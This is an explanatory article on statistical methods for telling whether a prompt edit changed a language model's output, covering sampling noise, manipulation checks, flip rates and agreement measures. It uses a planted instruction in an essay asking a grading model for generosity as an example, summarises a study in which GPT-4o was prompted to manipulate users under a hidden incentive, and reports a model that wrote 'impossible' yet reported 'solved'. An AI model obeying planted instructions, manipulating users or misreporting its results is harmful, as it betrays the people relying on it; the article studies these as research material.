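# How to measure whether a prompt changed a language model's output

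## What it means for a prompt to change a model's output

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, which may contain a question, instructions or a whole document, it returns an answer. Much of the research on these models consists of changing the prompt and seeing what happens to the answer. Security researchers hide a command in a web page to see whether a model that reads the page will follow it. Psychologists describe the same choice to a model once as a gain and once as a loss. Developers tell a model to sound less sure of itself. They all then have to decide whether the change in the prompt affected the answer, which is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

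Researchers had documented before 2025 that rewording a prompt can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. One 2024 evaluation, with 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances, found that paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Another found a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. That model is old now, but the effect persists. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured it in 50 open models and found that larger size and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) reduce it. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, also found it, in models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial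 systems. The sensitivity of those commercial systems still needs to be measured.

### An answer is one draw from a distribution

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this step as a weighted random choice, in which more likely tokens come up more often. The program adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. Researchers call this process sampling.

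Suppose a model asked to mark an essay gives 66 with probability 0.5, 65 with probability 0.3 and 68 with probability 0.2. Two runs of the identical prompt will give different marks 62% of the time. The prompt determines the distribution, which is the full set of possible answers with their probabilities, and each run prints one draw from it. If a researcher compares one answer from before an edit to the prompt with one from after it, whether the two answers match doesn't reliably show whether the edit changed the distribution.

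Temperature is a number that the user sends with the prompt to set how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At 0 the program takes the most probable token every time, at least in theory. Temperature changes how the program picks from the model's probabilities, whereas an edit to the prompt changes what the model computes. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value but the default. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, left temperature out of its requests to some reasoning models because those models do not accept 0.

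Even where temperature 0 is available, it does not guarantee identical outputs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reported 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The outputs differed because the server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size changes with demand. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which changes the sums very slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks. When the lab switched to arithmetic routines that do not depend on batch size,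 all 1,000 runs produced the same text.

How much this run-to-run variation matters depends on the task. *M-GATE* attributes the remaining variation to the few items on which a model gives two options nearly equal probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) supports this explanation: it found that token probabilities hardly moved from run to run when they were close to 0 or 1, but moved noticeably between 0.2 and 0.8. For longer tasks, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. Scores varied between identical runs, and setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variance; for one model, the variance rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. An early difference of one token has many more steps in which to grow in a long task than in a one-word answer.

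Temperature 0 can also bias a result. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites an example from Miller in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the expected score on true-or-false questions from 2/3 to 3/4, with no change to the model or the prompt. These figures follow if the probability of a right answer varies evenly across questions between 1/3 and 1. At temperature 1, the model is then right two thirds of the time on average. At temperature 0, it is right whenever that probability exceeds 1/2, which holds for three quarters of the questions. A study of prompts therefore has to keep the temperature constant, and several runs at an ordinary temperature show more about the output distribution than a single run at 0.

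### Treatments and controls

The treatment is the prompt change that a study tests, and the control is the same prompt without that change. Three kinds of treatment are common.

An injected instruction is a command that someone plants in material the model has to process. For example, a student might add a line of white text to an essay, asking the grader to be generous. We would then measure whether the line raises the essay's marks, even though the person who wrote the grading prompt never asked for generosity.

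A framing changes how the prompt presents the task but not the material itself. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They used four prompts for each pair: a neutral one and three that stressed support, contradiction and missing information, respectively.

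A confidence setting is a sentence in the prompt that specifies how sure the model should be or how far it should trust a source (for example, that a quoted document is 90% reliable). One prompt in *SteerConf* (2025) instructs the model to be very cautious and to report low confidence on almost every answer. Where this sentence appears is also part of the treatment. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) puts the same confidence phrases in the user's question in one version and in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in another.

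A good control differs from the treated prompt in only one respect, which is hard to achieve. The prompts behind *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) come close. They all end with the same block, which asks for the answer, a defence of it and two reports of confidence, and only the opening block varies. But the persuasive version asks for the answer that the model believes to be factually correct, delivered as confidently as possible, while the neutral version asks for "an answer". A difference in output could come from the request for confidence or from the request for the answer the model believes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, regard this as a general problem, because nobody can change an idea in a prompt without also changing its wording. They recommend also measuring how much a harmless paraphrase changes the output.

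### Eight essays

The marks below come from an invented example in which a model grades eight essays out of 100, with a pass mark of 60. The first run is the control. The repeat run uses the same prompt, to show how much the marks vary without any treatment. The "raised" condition injects a request for generosity into the prompt, and the "reordered" condition gives the prompt a new framing.

| Essay | First run | Repeat run | "Raised" | "Reordered" |
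|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| B | 42 | 41 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 48 | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| D | 55 | 54 | 59 | 48 |
| E | 66 | 65 | 68 | 71 |
| F | 71 | 72 | 75 | 66 |
| G | 78 | 77 | 83 | 90 |
| H | 90 | 91 | 91 | 78 |

### Four questions in one

"Did the output change?" can mean at least four things.

In the simplest sense, a prompt changes a model's output if any output differs. But sampling alone can make two outputs differ. Essay A, for example, got 35 in the first run and 36 in the repeat run, with nothing added to the prompt. Whether a difference appears also depends on the form of the output, since a model that reported only pass or fail would have printed "fail" both times.

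A prompt can also shift the distribution of a model's possible outputs. Yang and colleagues describe a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. "Yes" is still by far the most likely answer, and the model would still give it at temperature 0. Over many sampled runs, however, the share of other answers would triple, from 5% to 15%. Liu and Chu define prompt sensitivity as the difference in the log probability of the next token between two prompts with the same meaning. In the models they studied, the internal representations of two such prompts moved further apart from layer to layer, and forcing them together at one layer reduced the sensitivity. Qin and colleagues look at how combinations of words in the prompt contribute to the output, and report severe changes in those contributions even when the output stays the same. Those changes help explain why a model is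 unstable, but they don't change what the model does for someone who sees only its answers.

The direction of the changes also matters. If a new framing changes ten answers from "yes" to "no" and ten others from "no" to "yes", twenty answers have changed but the total number of "yes" answers is the same. Kim and colleagues measure the two effects separately. Frame sensitivity is the share of examples that get different labels under any two of the frames, regardless of direction. Bias shift is the change in how often the model picks a given label when the prompt stresses that label, compared with the neutral prompt. A researcher who wants to know whether an injected plea for generosity worked needs a measure of direction, because marks can change in both directions without the grader becoming more generous.

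Finally, the question may be about order. A change in the average doesn't settle this, because adding five marks to every essay changes the average but not the ranking, while swapping the top essay's marks with another's changes the ranking but not the average. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), several models received the same set of genes and had to return a ranked list of 20 under two prompts with nearly the same meaning. The overlap between the lists ranged from almost complete to minimal, depending on the model. Overlap measures which genes make the list, not their order within it, but a place in the top 20 does depend on rank. The differences persisted even when each prompt gave very stable lists from run to run, so stability across repeat runs is no evidence that the wording made no difference.

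### Pairing, power and false negatives

The marks in the first run range from 35 to 90, and most of that spread comes from differences between the essays. If the control and treated prompts were given different essays, a chance difference between the two groups could look like an effect of the treatment, or hide one. Pairing by item avoids this problem. The researcher runs the same essays through both prompts and compares each essay's mark under one prompt with its mark under the other.

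*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much pairing and averaging reduce the noise in a comparison. A score's total variance is the sum of the variance from which questions happen to be in the test and the variance from the model's differing answers to the same question. Pairing two scores question by question reduces the first, and averaging over several runs reduces the second. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, the standard error of a single score at 50% accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two unpaired scores is √2 times larger, and significance at the usual 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, so the scores must be about 11 points apart. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang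 compared different models, not different prompts, but expects even larger gains in controlled experiments on similar models, and one model under two prompts should be about as similar as a pair can get.

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. If the threshold for significance is 11 points and the true difference is also 11 points, the measured difference will fall short of the threshold about half the time, so the power is only about 50%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which requires a true difference larger than the threshold.

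Studies of prompts can have very low statistical power. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), on auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, simulates the most natural small experiment, with one model, one prompt, two conditions and five runs per condition. Even for a large effect, the power was 0.15 to 0.19 with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, and 0.17 to 0.23 with a t-test, which compares averages. More than three quarters of such experiments would miss the effect. Pooling eight prompts and three models in each test gave much higher power, but the paper treats those values as an upper bound because someone auditing a single prompt doesn't have the pooled data.

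A false negative is a result of "no effect" when there is an effect. It can occur because the test has low power or because the measure does not fit the question, as when someone counts changed answers to detect a drop from 0.95 to 0.85. The treatment may also have failed to change what it was meant to manipulate, such as the model's stated confidence, which a manipulation check measures separately. Researchers can also check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where a sound test should find no difference, and adds positive controls, which are cases with a known effect that the test should detect.

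## Manipulation checks and their false negatives

A manipulation check is a separate measurement of whether a treatment changed what the researcher meant it to change. Experimental psychologists have used such checks since the 1950s, mainly because they can't set a person's state of mind directly. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) describes a classic case, Stanley Schachter's test of whether anxiety makes people seek company. A stern experimenter in a white lab coat told participants that they were about to receive a series of electric shocks. The participants then rated how anxious they felt, which was the manipulation check, and after that said whether they would rather wait alone or with others, which was the outcome measure.

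When someone adds a plea for generosity to an essay-grading model's prompt, the outcome to measure is the marks. As a manipulation check, a researcher could ask the model, under the same prompt, how leniently it will grade. If the marks don't change, the answer should help explain why.

Some manipulation checks test only whether the participant took in the treatment. *No Harm in Checking* (2018) recommends factual manipulation checks, which are questions about what the experimental material contained. A correct answer shows that the participant read the material, but not that it had the intended effect. These checks are even weaker for a language model, because the treatment is usually still in the prompt when the model is asked the question, so it can copy the answer.

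### What a check adds and what it disturbs

Manipulation checks are most useful when the outcome doesn't change. *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks* (Trafimow, 2020) describes a hypothetical experiment that tries to make pilots more alert and then tests them on a flight simulator. If they fly no better, either alertness doesn't matter or the treatment failed to increase it, and measuring alertness helps to tell which. If they do fly better, the treatment clearly did something. Measuring alertness then adds little, because the treatment might also have raised the pilots' motivation, which might have improved their flying.

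Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, doubt that checks help much even when the outcome doesn't change, since a check could pass because some other quality changed along with the intended one. Theirs is a minority view, as about 78% of the 101 researchers they surveyed at a social psychology meeting said that a well-designed laboratory experiment needs a manipulation check. *The Key Role of Manipulation Checks for Validity Control* defends the majority position on the grounds that checks test the premises that any test of a hypothesis depends on.

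Hauser and colleagues raise a different objection, that a check can itself change what happens later in the experiment. In one study they cite, sadness lowered people's ratings of their lives overall, but the effect disappeared if the researchers first asked about the participants' feelings. In other experiments, the difficulty of a memory task affected later judgments only when people had rated that difficulty beforehand, so the check may have created the effect. Few researchers test for this. Of 614 psychology papers that Hauser and colleagues catalogued, 204 included a manipulation check, and 180 of those used a verbal check that always came at the same point in the procedure.

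Moving the check to the end protects the outcome but makes the check less reliable. A person who was angry and has since punished the offender may no longer report any anger. Another may conclude from having punished someone that they must have been angry. Hauser and colleagues recommend either testing the treatment in a separate pilot study or running four groups, with and without the treatment and with and without the check, to see whether the check alters the result.

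The problem is easier to solve for language models. Within one conversation, the check question and the model's reply become part of the input for its next answer, so they can affect the outcome, as they can with people. But a researcher can ask the check question and the outcome question in two separate conversations that start from the same prompt. As long as the system carries no memory between conversations, the check can't affect the outcome. However, the check then shows what the prompt tends to do rather than what happened in a particular run.

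### The inference from a failed check

Researchers often reason from a failed check as follows:

1. If the treatment had worked, the check would have moved.
2. The check did not move.
3. So the treatment did not work.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is often false.

The measure may be too coarse. In the table of eight essays, the "raised" condition adds between 1 and 5 marks to every essay, yet no essay crosses the pass mark of 60. A check that recorded only pass or fail would find no change. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied how far conversations with an AI assistant change people's beliefs. They had participants rate each belief on a slider from 0 to 100, because a scale with only a few points can miss small shifts.

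The measure may also be at its ceiling before the treatment starts. A grader that rates its own leniency at 5 out of 5 under the control prompt can't go higher when a prompt asks it to be generous. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found a similar problem in the outcome measure for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. They tested whether describing an imaginary user as fond of risk or averse to it changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. The average shift in probability was 0.19, smaller than in four other models. The model seemed stable only because it strongly favoured one option from the start. When the researchers blocked one internal route that could carry information about risk, which also weakened that built-in preference, the average shift rose to 0.43.

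A check can also measure the wrong thing. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* points out that some checks measure how much control people had in an event they remember, when the experiment depends on how much control they feel now. Ren and colleagues edited models' internal activity to remove the unwanted influence of the risk description. The edit removed 56% to 86% of the shift in seven-point ratings, but only 13% to 31% of the shift in choices between two options. Anyone who checked only the ratings would conclude that most of the influence was gone.

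Finally, a check can miss a real change because it has too few items. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, changing the assistant's style raised participants' average on the check questions about style from 4.72 to 5.23 out of 7. With 120 people in each group, the difference was significant (p = 0.012), but it was only a third of a standard deviation. A check with 40 people per group would detect an effect of that size about 30% of the time. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 195 people per group.

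### How much a failed check shows

Suppose a check is run on 1,000 treatments, half of which work. With a 5% false alarm rate, the check moves for 25 of the 500 treatments that don't work and fails for the other 475. If its power is 30%, it also fails for 350 of the 500 that do work, so 350 of the 825 failed checks, or 42%, belong to treatments that worked. If its power is 90%, it fails for only 50 of the working treatments, and the share drops to 50 out of 525, or 10%.

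In general, if π is the probability before the check that the treatment works and α is the false alarm rate, then

P(worked | check failed) = π(1 − power) / [π(1 − power) + (1 − π)(1 − α)].

A plain instruction to a capable model usually has some effect, so 50% may be too low a starting point. The last column below starts from 80%.

| Power of the check | Chance that the treatment worked, from even odds | Chance that it worked, from 80% |
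|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 75% |
| 50% | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 17% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 30% |

A researcher who was fairly confident in a treatment should therefore stay fairly confident after a weak check fails. Sawyer, Lynch and Brinberg (1995) used this kind of reasoning in *A Bayesian Analysis of the Information Value of Manipulation and Confounding Checks* to work out when a check helps decide between rival theories.

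A coarse scale, a ceiling and a misdirected question all reduce a manipulation check's power. If the check measures entirely the wrong thing, it registers a change no more often for treatments that work than for treatments that don't. Its power then equals the 5% false alarm rate, and the formula returns the prior probability unchanged. A failure of such a check is no evidence about whether the treatment worked, and adding items won't help.

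Researchers can measure a check's power in a pilot study, using a positive control about as strong as the treatment being tested. An instruction to give every essay full marks would be too strong, because nearly any check could detect it. Pilots can also reveal badly worded questions. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* excluded 68% of its sample for failing the checks. Its discussion section acknowledges that some people may have misunderstood the questions, or that the treatment may have influenced them without their noticing, and that it would have been better to pilot the final materials.

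Published studies in some areas rarely report failed manipulation checks. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral judgment, includes 58 effect sizes from studies with a manipulation check, and the studies reported a successful check for 56 of them. Nearly all the treatments may have worked, but researchers may also be reluctant to publish an experiment whose check failed.

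### When the check passes and the behaviour stays the same

A passed check is strong evidence that the treatment worked only if ineffective treatments rarely pass. If they pass 5% of the time, then by the same arithmetic a pass raises the chance that the treatment worked from 50% to 86% with 30% power, and to 95% with 90% power. With language models, ineffective treatments can easily pass more often than that, because a model that reads "you are an agreeable person" can describe itself as agreeable without behaving any differently.

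*The Personality Illusion* (2025) examined this gap by giving models personality questionnaires and measuring two kinds of behaviour, sycophancy and risk-taking. In people, agreeableness predicts sycophantic tendencies and self-regulation goes with taking fewer risks, but in the models these associations were weak or absent. The study then assigned the traits in the prompt, using three ways of writing a persona, to test whether self-reports and behaviour would move together, and reports that they did not. A personality questionnaire is a broad measure, however. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also asks models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific policy in a specific task, which is closer to the behaviour a check is meant to stand for.

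A treatment can also change other behaviour along with the intended behaviour. Ren and colleagues designed their study to detect this. Researchers who use models to simulate people describe a person in the prompt and ask what that person would choose. If only the person's attitude to risk changes, only choices about risk should change. In one of the study's examples, the model chooses between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales, and separately between an orange phone case and a grey one. The prompt may leave out the person's taste in colour, give a preference for vivid or muted colours, or state that the person has no preference. "No preference" means that the choice of case shouldn't depend on the person's attitude to risk, not that the model has to choose each case half the time.

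Ren and colleagues measured how much the probability of choosing one of two options changed when the prompt described the user as risk-averse instead of risk-loving, and counted an absolute difference above 0.15 as a shift. They tested five open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, on 477 artificial decision settings that they had not used to choose the prompt format. When the prompt gave a preference about colour or, in other settings, sound, at most 3.6% of the settings showed a shift. When it stated that the user had no preference, between 37.7% and 76.3% did, depending on the model. On a separate set of 160 questions, which also covered page layouts and hues, the range was 51% to 81%. The description of risk kept almost all of its effect on the choices about risk, so a check of the intended behaviour would have passed.

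Models also passed self-report checks. The researchers gave a model the same prompt and asked either which preference the prompt stated or which option the user would choose. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model correctly reported the lack of preference at least 90% of the time but still shifted its choices by more than 0.15. Asking what the prompt states is a factual check, so a correct answer shows only that the model can retrieve the statement.

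These shifts can distort the main result of an experiment. In 60 investment decisions, the models chose between a volatile fund and a stable one, whose brochures had randomly assigned colours. The prompts stated that the user had no colour preference. Describing the user as risk-loving raised the probability of choosing the volatile fund by an average of 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid label, but by 69.5 points when the labels were swapped. The 25.5-point gap, which should have been zero, is an average over five models. Three had large gaps and the other two had almost none. Leading commercial models are much larger and may do better or worse.

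Researchers can look for unintended changes by running each treatment's check on the other treatment. *Annie, Are You Okay?* had two treatments, one that adapted the assistant's style and one that adapted its advice to the user's context. Adapting to context made no difference to the average answers about style. Adapting the style lowered the answers about context by 0.35 points (p = 0.068), about two thirds the size of the intended effect on style. This drop is not significant at the usual 5% level, but that could be a false negative, because with 120 people per group the test would detect a true difference of that size less than half the time.

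### Checking the transcript

One way to avoid self-reports is to have someone else read what the model wrote. Shen and colleagues did this in a study of manipulative dialogues, in which 1,035 people discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions, the prompt gave the assistant manipulative tactics and a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. The other two conditions were controls. The outcome was the change in the participant's belief, and the manipulation check was whether the assistant pursued the incentive.

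Two trained annotators read 17 of the conversations and rated this from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.54 in the manipulative conditions and 1.42 in the controls. A language model scoring conversations on the same scale gave averages of 2.17 and 1.17. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the model's is about a third as large. With a subtler treatment, the model could easily have missed a difference that the annotators saw. Seventeen conversations, about three per condition, are probably enough to show a difference as large as the one the annotators found, but too few to show that the assistant followed its instructions in nearly every conversation.

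Shen and colleagues also point out that people in the harmful-incentive conditions were about twice as likely to move towards the harmful belief, but that result comes from the outcome measure, so it can't count as an independent check. Transcript checks also have limits. Of nine scores that they took from earlier methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, eight had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed.

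### Dropping the cases that fail

Excluding participants because a check shows they didn't respond to the treatment can bias a study's results. *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) gives an example. Participants read a fictional news story about either economic decline or prosperity, and then had to say which of the two it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, so dropping the people who answered wrongly mixed the effect of the story with the effect of those beliefs, and supported a hypothesis that was probably false.

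Suppose, for example, that 50 pessimists and 50 optimists read each story, and that neither story affects the outcome. Pessimists score 4 and optimists score 6, so both groups average 5. All the pessimists but only half the optimists correctly identify the story about decline, while all the optimists but only half the pessimists correctly identify the story about prosperity. After the researcher drops everyone who failed, the decline group has 50 pessimists and 25 optimists, with an average of 4.67. The prosperity group has 25 pessimists and 50 optimists, with an average of 5.33. The exclusions have created a difference of 0.67, even though the failure rate was 25% in both groups. This happens because dropping people based on something measured after the treatment can undo the balance that random assignment created.

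Schachter ran a similar risk in his follow-up experiments. The threat of shocks didn't significantly raise anxiety overall, so he regrouped the participants by the anxiety they reported, and a relation between anxiety and seeking company became significant. But this result was only a correlation, because people who are more anxious may differ in many other ways.

Part of this carries over to language models. Repeated runs of one model on one prompt differ only in which tokens the program drew, not in their earlier beliefs. That is enough to cause bias if the check comes after the outcome in the same conversation. Suppose the earlier essay can get marks of 65, 66 and 68 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 66.1. A plea for generosity has no effect on these probabilities, but the model, when asked afterwards, calls its marking generous only if it gave 66 or more. Dropping the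 treated runs that fail this check raises their average to 66.57, so the plea seems to have added almost half a mark.

If the check runs in a separate conversation, its result can't depend on which mark the program drew. Dropping essays that fail the check then doesn't harm the comparison on any single essay, as long as the researcher drops them from both conditions. But the average then covers only the essays on which the check's result changed, and the effect may be larger on those than on the rest. Dropping whole models that fail is more like dropping human participants, because models differ in their tendencies before any treatment.

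A researcher can run the same model on the same item under both prompts, and so find the items that pass the check under both. This is impossible with people, because nobody can find out how someone who read the story about decline would have answered after reading only the one about prosperity. The effect on the items that pass under both prompts is worth reporting as an extra result, but the main estimate should include every run. If some items must be excluded, for example because the model's answers to them are unreadable, the researcher should choose them from the control runs before looking at any treated output.

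## Exact match and flip rate

The most direct way to tell whether a prompt changed a model's answers is to compare them item by item. Exact match is the share of items on which two conditions give identical output. When outputs fall into categories, such as "yes" and "no", researchers usually report the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the category differs. If exact match is computed on the same categories, the two shares add up to 1. Both measures depend heavily on which part of the output the researcher compares.

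### Text, answer and verdict

A grading model might reply with a paragraph of comments and a mark, which a teacher then turns into a pass or a fail. A researcher can look for exact matches between the whole texts, the marks or the verdicts. Identical texts contain identical marks, and identical marks lead to identical verdicts, so the exact match rate can only rise or stay the same from text to mark to verdict.

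For the eight essays, a comparison of each condition with the first run gives these results:

| Condition | Identical marks | Flipped verdicts, pass mark 60 | Flipped verdicts, pass mark 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| "Raised" | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| "Reordered" | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Every essay's mark changes in every comparison, including the repeat run, which used an unchanged prompt. If these changes were proof that the plea for generosity worked, the repeat run would show an effect too, which would be a false positive. With a pass mark of 60, no verdict flips under either treatment, even though both treatments changed all eight marks. Concluding from the verdicts that the treatments did nothing would be a false negative.

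Lowering the pass mark to 50 changes the result again. Essay C now passes in the "raised" condition. In the "reordered" condition, C passes and D fails, so a quarter of the verdicts flip but the number of passes stays at five.

Verdicts flip only for items close to the boundary, so the flip rate depends on which items are used as well as on the treatment. Suppose a model marks 300 essays, with five at every mark from 30 to 89, and adding a plea for generosity to the prompt raises each mark by exactly 4. If the pass mark is 60, only the 20 essays originally marked 56 to 59 go from fail to pass, so the flip rate is 6.7%. A random sample of eight essays would include none of those 20 about 57% of the time.

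The flip rate can also miss a change in probability. When the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, as in the example from Yang and colleagues, the flip rate stays at zero if the researcher always takes the most likely answer. If each prompt instead produces one sampled answer, two runs at 0.95 will give different answers 9.5% of the time, and a run at 0.95 will differ from a run at 0.85 18.5% of the time. Sampling makes the shift visible, but it also adds flips that the treatment didn't cause.

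The rules for extracting an answer also matter. Kim and colleagues had models label pairs of sentences under four differently framed prompts and required the label in a fixed format. They treated unreadable labels as invalid predictions and separately counted replies that broke the format but still contained a recognisable label. Without that count, a prompt that only makes a model break the format more often could be mistaken for one that changes which label it gives.

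Flip rate can also fail to detect a change when one verdict covers very different behaviours. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the stated load or speed was impossible because the beam would already have collapsed or the disk would have burst. A model could reject such a problem by reporting "cannot solve" or by withholding a required value. Any other result counted as a miss, including a call that returned no usable reply. Google's Gemini 4 Argon missed 17 of the 20 impossible beam problems. It accepted 2, and the other 15 calls ended without an answer, most of them at the time limit. If a new prompt had made the model accept those 15 problems and changed nothing else, the flip rate would have been zero.

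A treatment can also change how a model reaches its answer without flipping the verdict. The beams in this study change thickness at the middle support, where standard theory uses the strength of the weaker section. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had often used the stronger section, which made most of the impossible loads look possible. Yang and Wang then stated the rule in the prompt and added that all the data were exact. Rejections rose only from 0 to 5 of 20. But all 15 replies that still accepted the load now used the weaker section, and in 13 of them the model wrote that the load was impossible but still reported "solved".

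### What zero flips can show

If the true flip rate is f, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent items is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest flip rate that would still produce no flips at least 5% of the time is therefore

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If none of eight essays flips, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the flip rate is 31%, so nearly a third of all similar essays could flip under the same treatment. With no flips, the bound is 14% for 20 items and about 3% for 100. For more than about 30 items, 3/n is a good approximation. A researcher who wants to show that fewer than 5% of answers flip needs at least 59 items without a flip, or 299 to show that fewer than 1% do.

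The formula assumes that the items are a random sample of the cases the researcher cares about. Eight lightly edited copies of one essay would probably all flip or all stay the same, so they provide little more evidence than one essay. The bound also applies only to flips, so the underlying marks could all have risen even if 10,000 verdicts stayed the same.

### Changes under at least one framing

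Many studies test several versions of a prompt and count an item as changed if any version gives a different answer. The frame sensitivity measure of Kim and colleagues works this way. For N pairs of sentences, each labelled under all four prompts, it is

FrameSens = (1/N) × (number of items i with ŷᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ ≠ ŷᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ for some prompts a and b),

where ŷᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾ is the label for item i under prompt a.

The share of items whose label changes under at least one framing grows with the number of framings, even if none of them has any effect. Suppose each framing gives a different label from the neutral prompt on 5% of items, purely by chance. With k independent framings, the share is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% for three, 23% for five and 40% for ten. The share grows more slowly if the same borderline items flip each time, but a study with ten framings will still tend to report more sensitivity than one with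 three. Reporting a separate flip rate for each framing avoids the problem.

Bias shift, by contrast, has a direction. If p_c is the prompt that stresses label c, the formula is

BiasShift_c = P(ŷ = c | p_c) − P(ŷ = c | p_neutral).

The results for three small open models were as follows, with bias shifts in percentage points:

| Model | Frame sensitivity | Shift to "supports" | Shift to "contradicts" | Shift to "leaves open" |
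|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 57.0% | +23.8 | +13.4 | +26.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.4% | +0.2 | +8.0 | +16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | −4.6 | +10.4 | +23.6 |

Frame sensitivity alone would be weak evidence here, because Kim and colleagues report no repeat run. For Qwen, random flips on about 9% of items per framing would be enough to produce the whole 24.4%. They would not produce the 16.2-point shift towards "leaves open", because repeat runs of one prompt choose any given label at the same rate on average. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence that the framings worked than their number. It also shows that a framing failed on Mistral, which chose "supports" less often when the prompt told it to look for support. Frame sensitivity counts those changes like any others.

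Labels can change even when the bias shift is near zero. Qwen chose "supports" almost exactly as often under the support prompt as under the neutral one. But the share of true contradictions that it labelled correctly fell from 80.7% to 69.3%, so at least 11 in every 100 of those pairs got a new label. Most of the new labels must have been "leaves open", which the support prompt's bias shift doesn't count.

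Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. SmolLM2 labelled 47.6% of pairs correctly under the neutral prompt and 45.8% under the contradiction prompt. But its accuracy rose from 28.9% to 44.6% on contradictions and fell from 22.2% to 0.6% on pairs that leave the question open. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, at least one in eight answers must have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

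### The phi coefficient and mutual information

For answers with two categories, a researcher can sort the items into a table with four cells. Let p₁₁ be the share of essays that pass under both prompts, p₀₀ the share that fail under both, p₁₀ the share that pass only under the control and p₀₁ the share that pass only under the treatment. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts, with pass written as 1 and fail as 0:

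φ = (p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁) / √(p₁· p₀· p·₁ p·₀).

Here p₁· and p₀· are the shares of passes and fails under the control, and p·₁ and p·₀ are the corresponding shares under the treatment. Phi is 1 if the verdicts always agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the treatment reverses every verdict. With a pass mark of 50, four of the "reordered" essays pass both times, two fail both times and one flips in each direction, so phi is 7/15, or 0.47.

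Mutual information measures how much the answer under one prompt helps to predict the answer under the other:

MI = Σ pₐᵦ log₂(pₐᵦ / (pₐ· p·ᵦ)), summed over the four cells.

Yang and colleagues trace its use for this purpose to MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark that changes the patient's gender or the writing style in medical cases. Higher values indicate more consistent answers. However, a treatment that turned every pass into a fail and every fail into a pass would score the same as one that changed nothing, because the answers would still be perfectly predictable. Phi distinguishes the two cases by its sign.

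Neither phi nor mutual information reliably measures agreement when nearly all answers are the same. With a pass mark of 60, half the essays pass in every condition and no verdict flips, so phi is 1 and mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two categories. With a pass mark of 30, every essay passes in every condition. Agreement is still perfect, but mutual information is 0 because the verdict never varies, and phi is undefined because it is 0 divided by 0.

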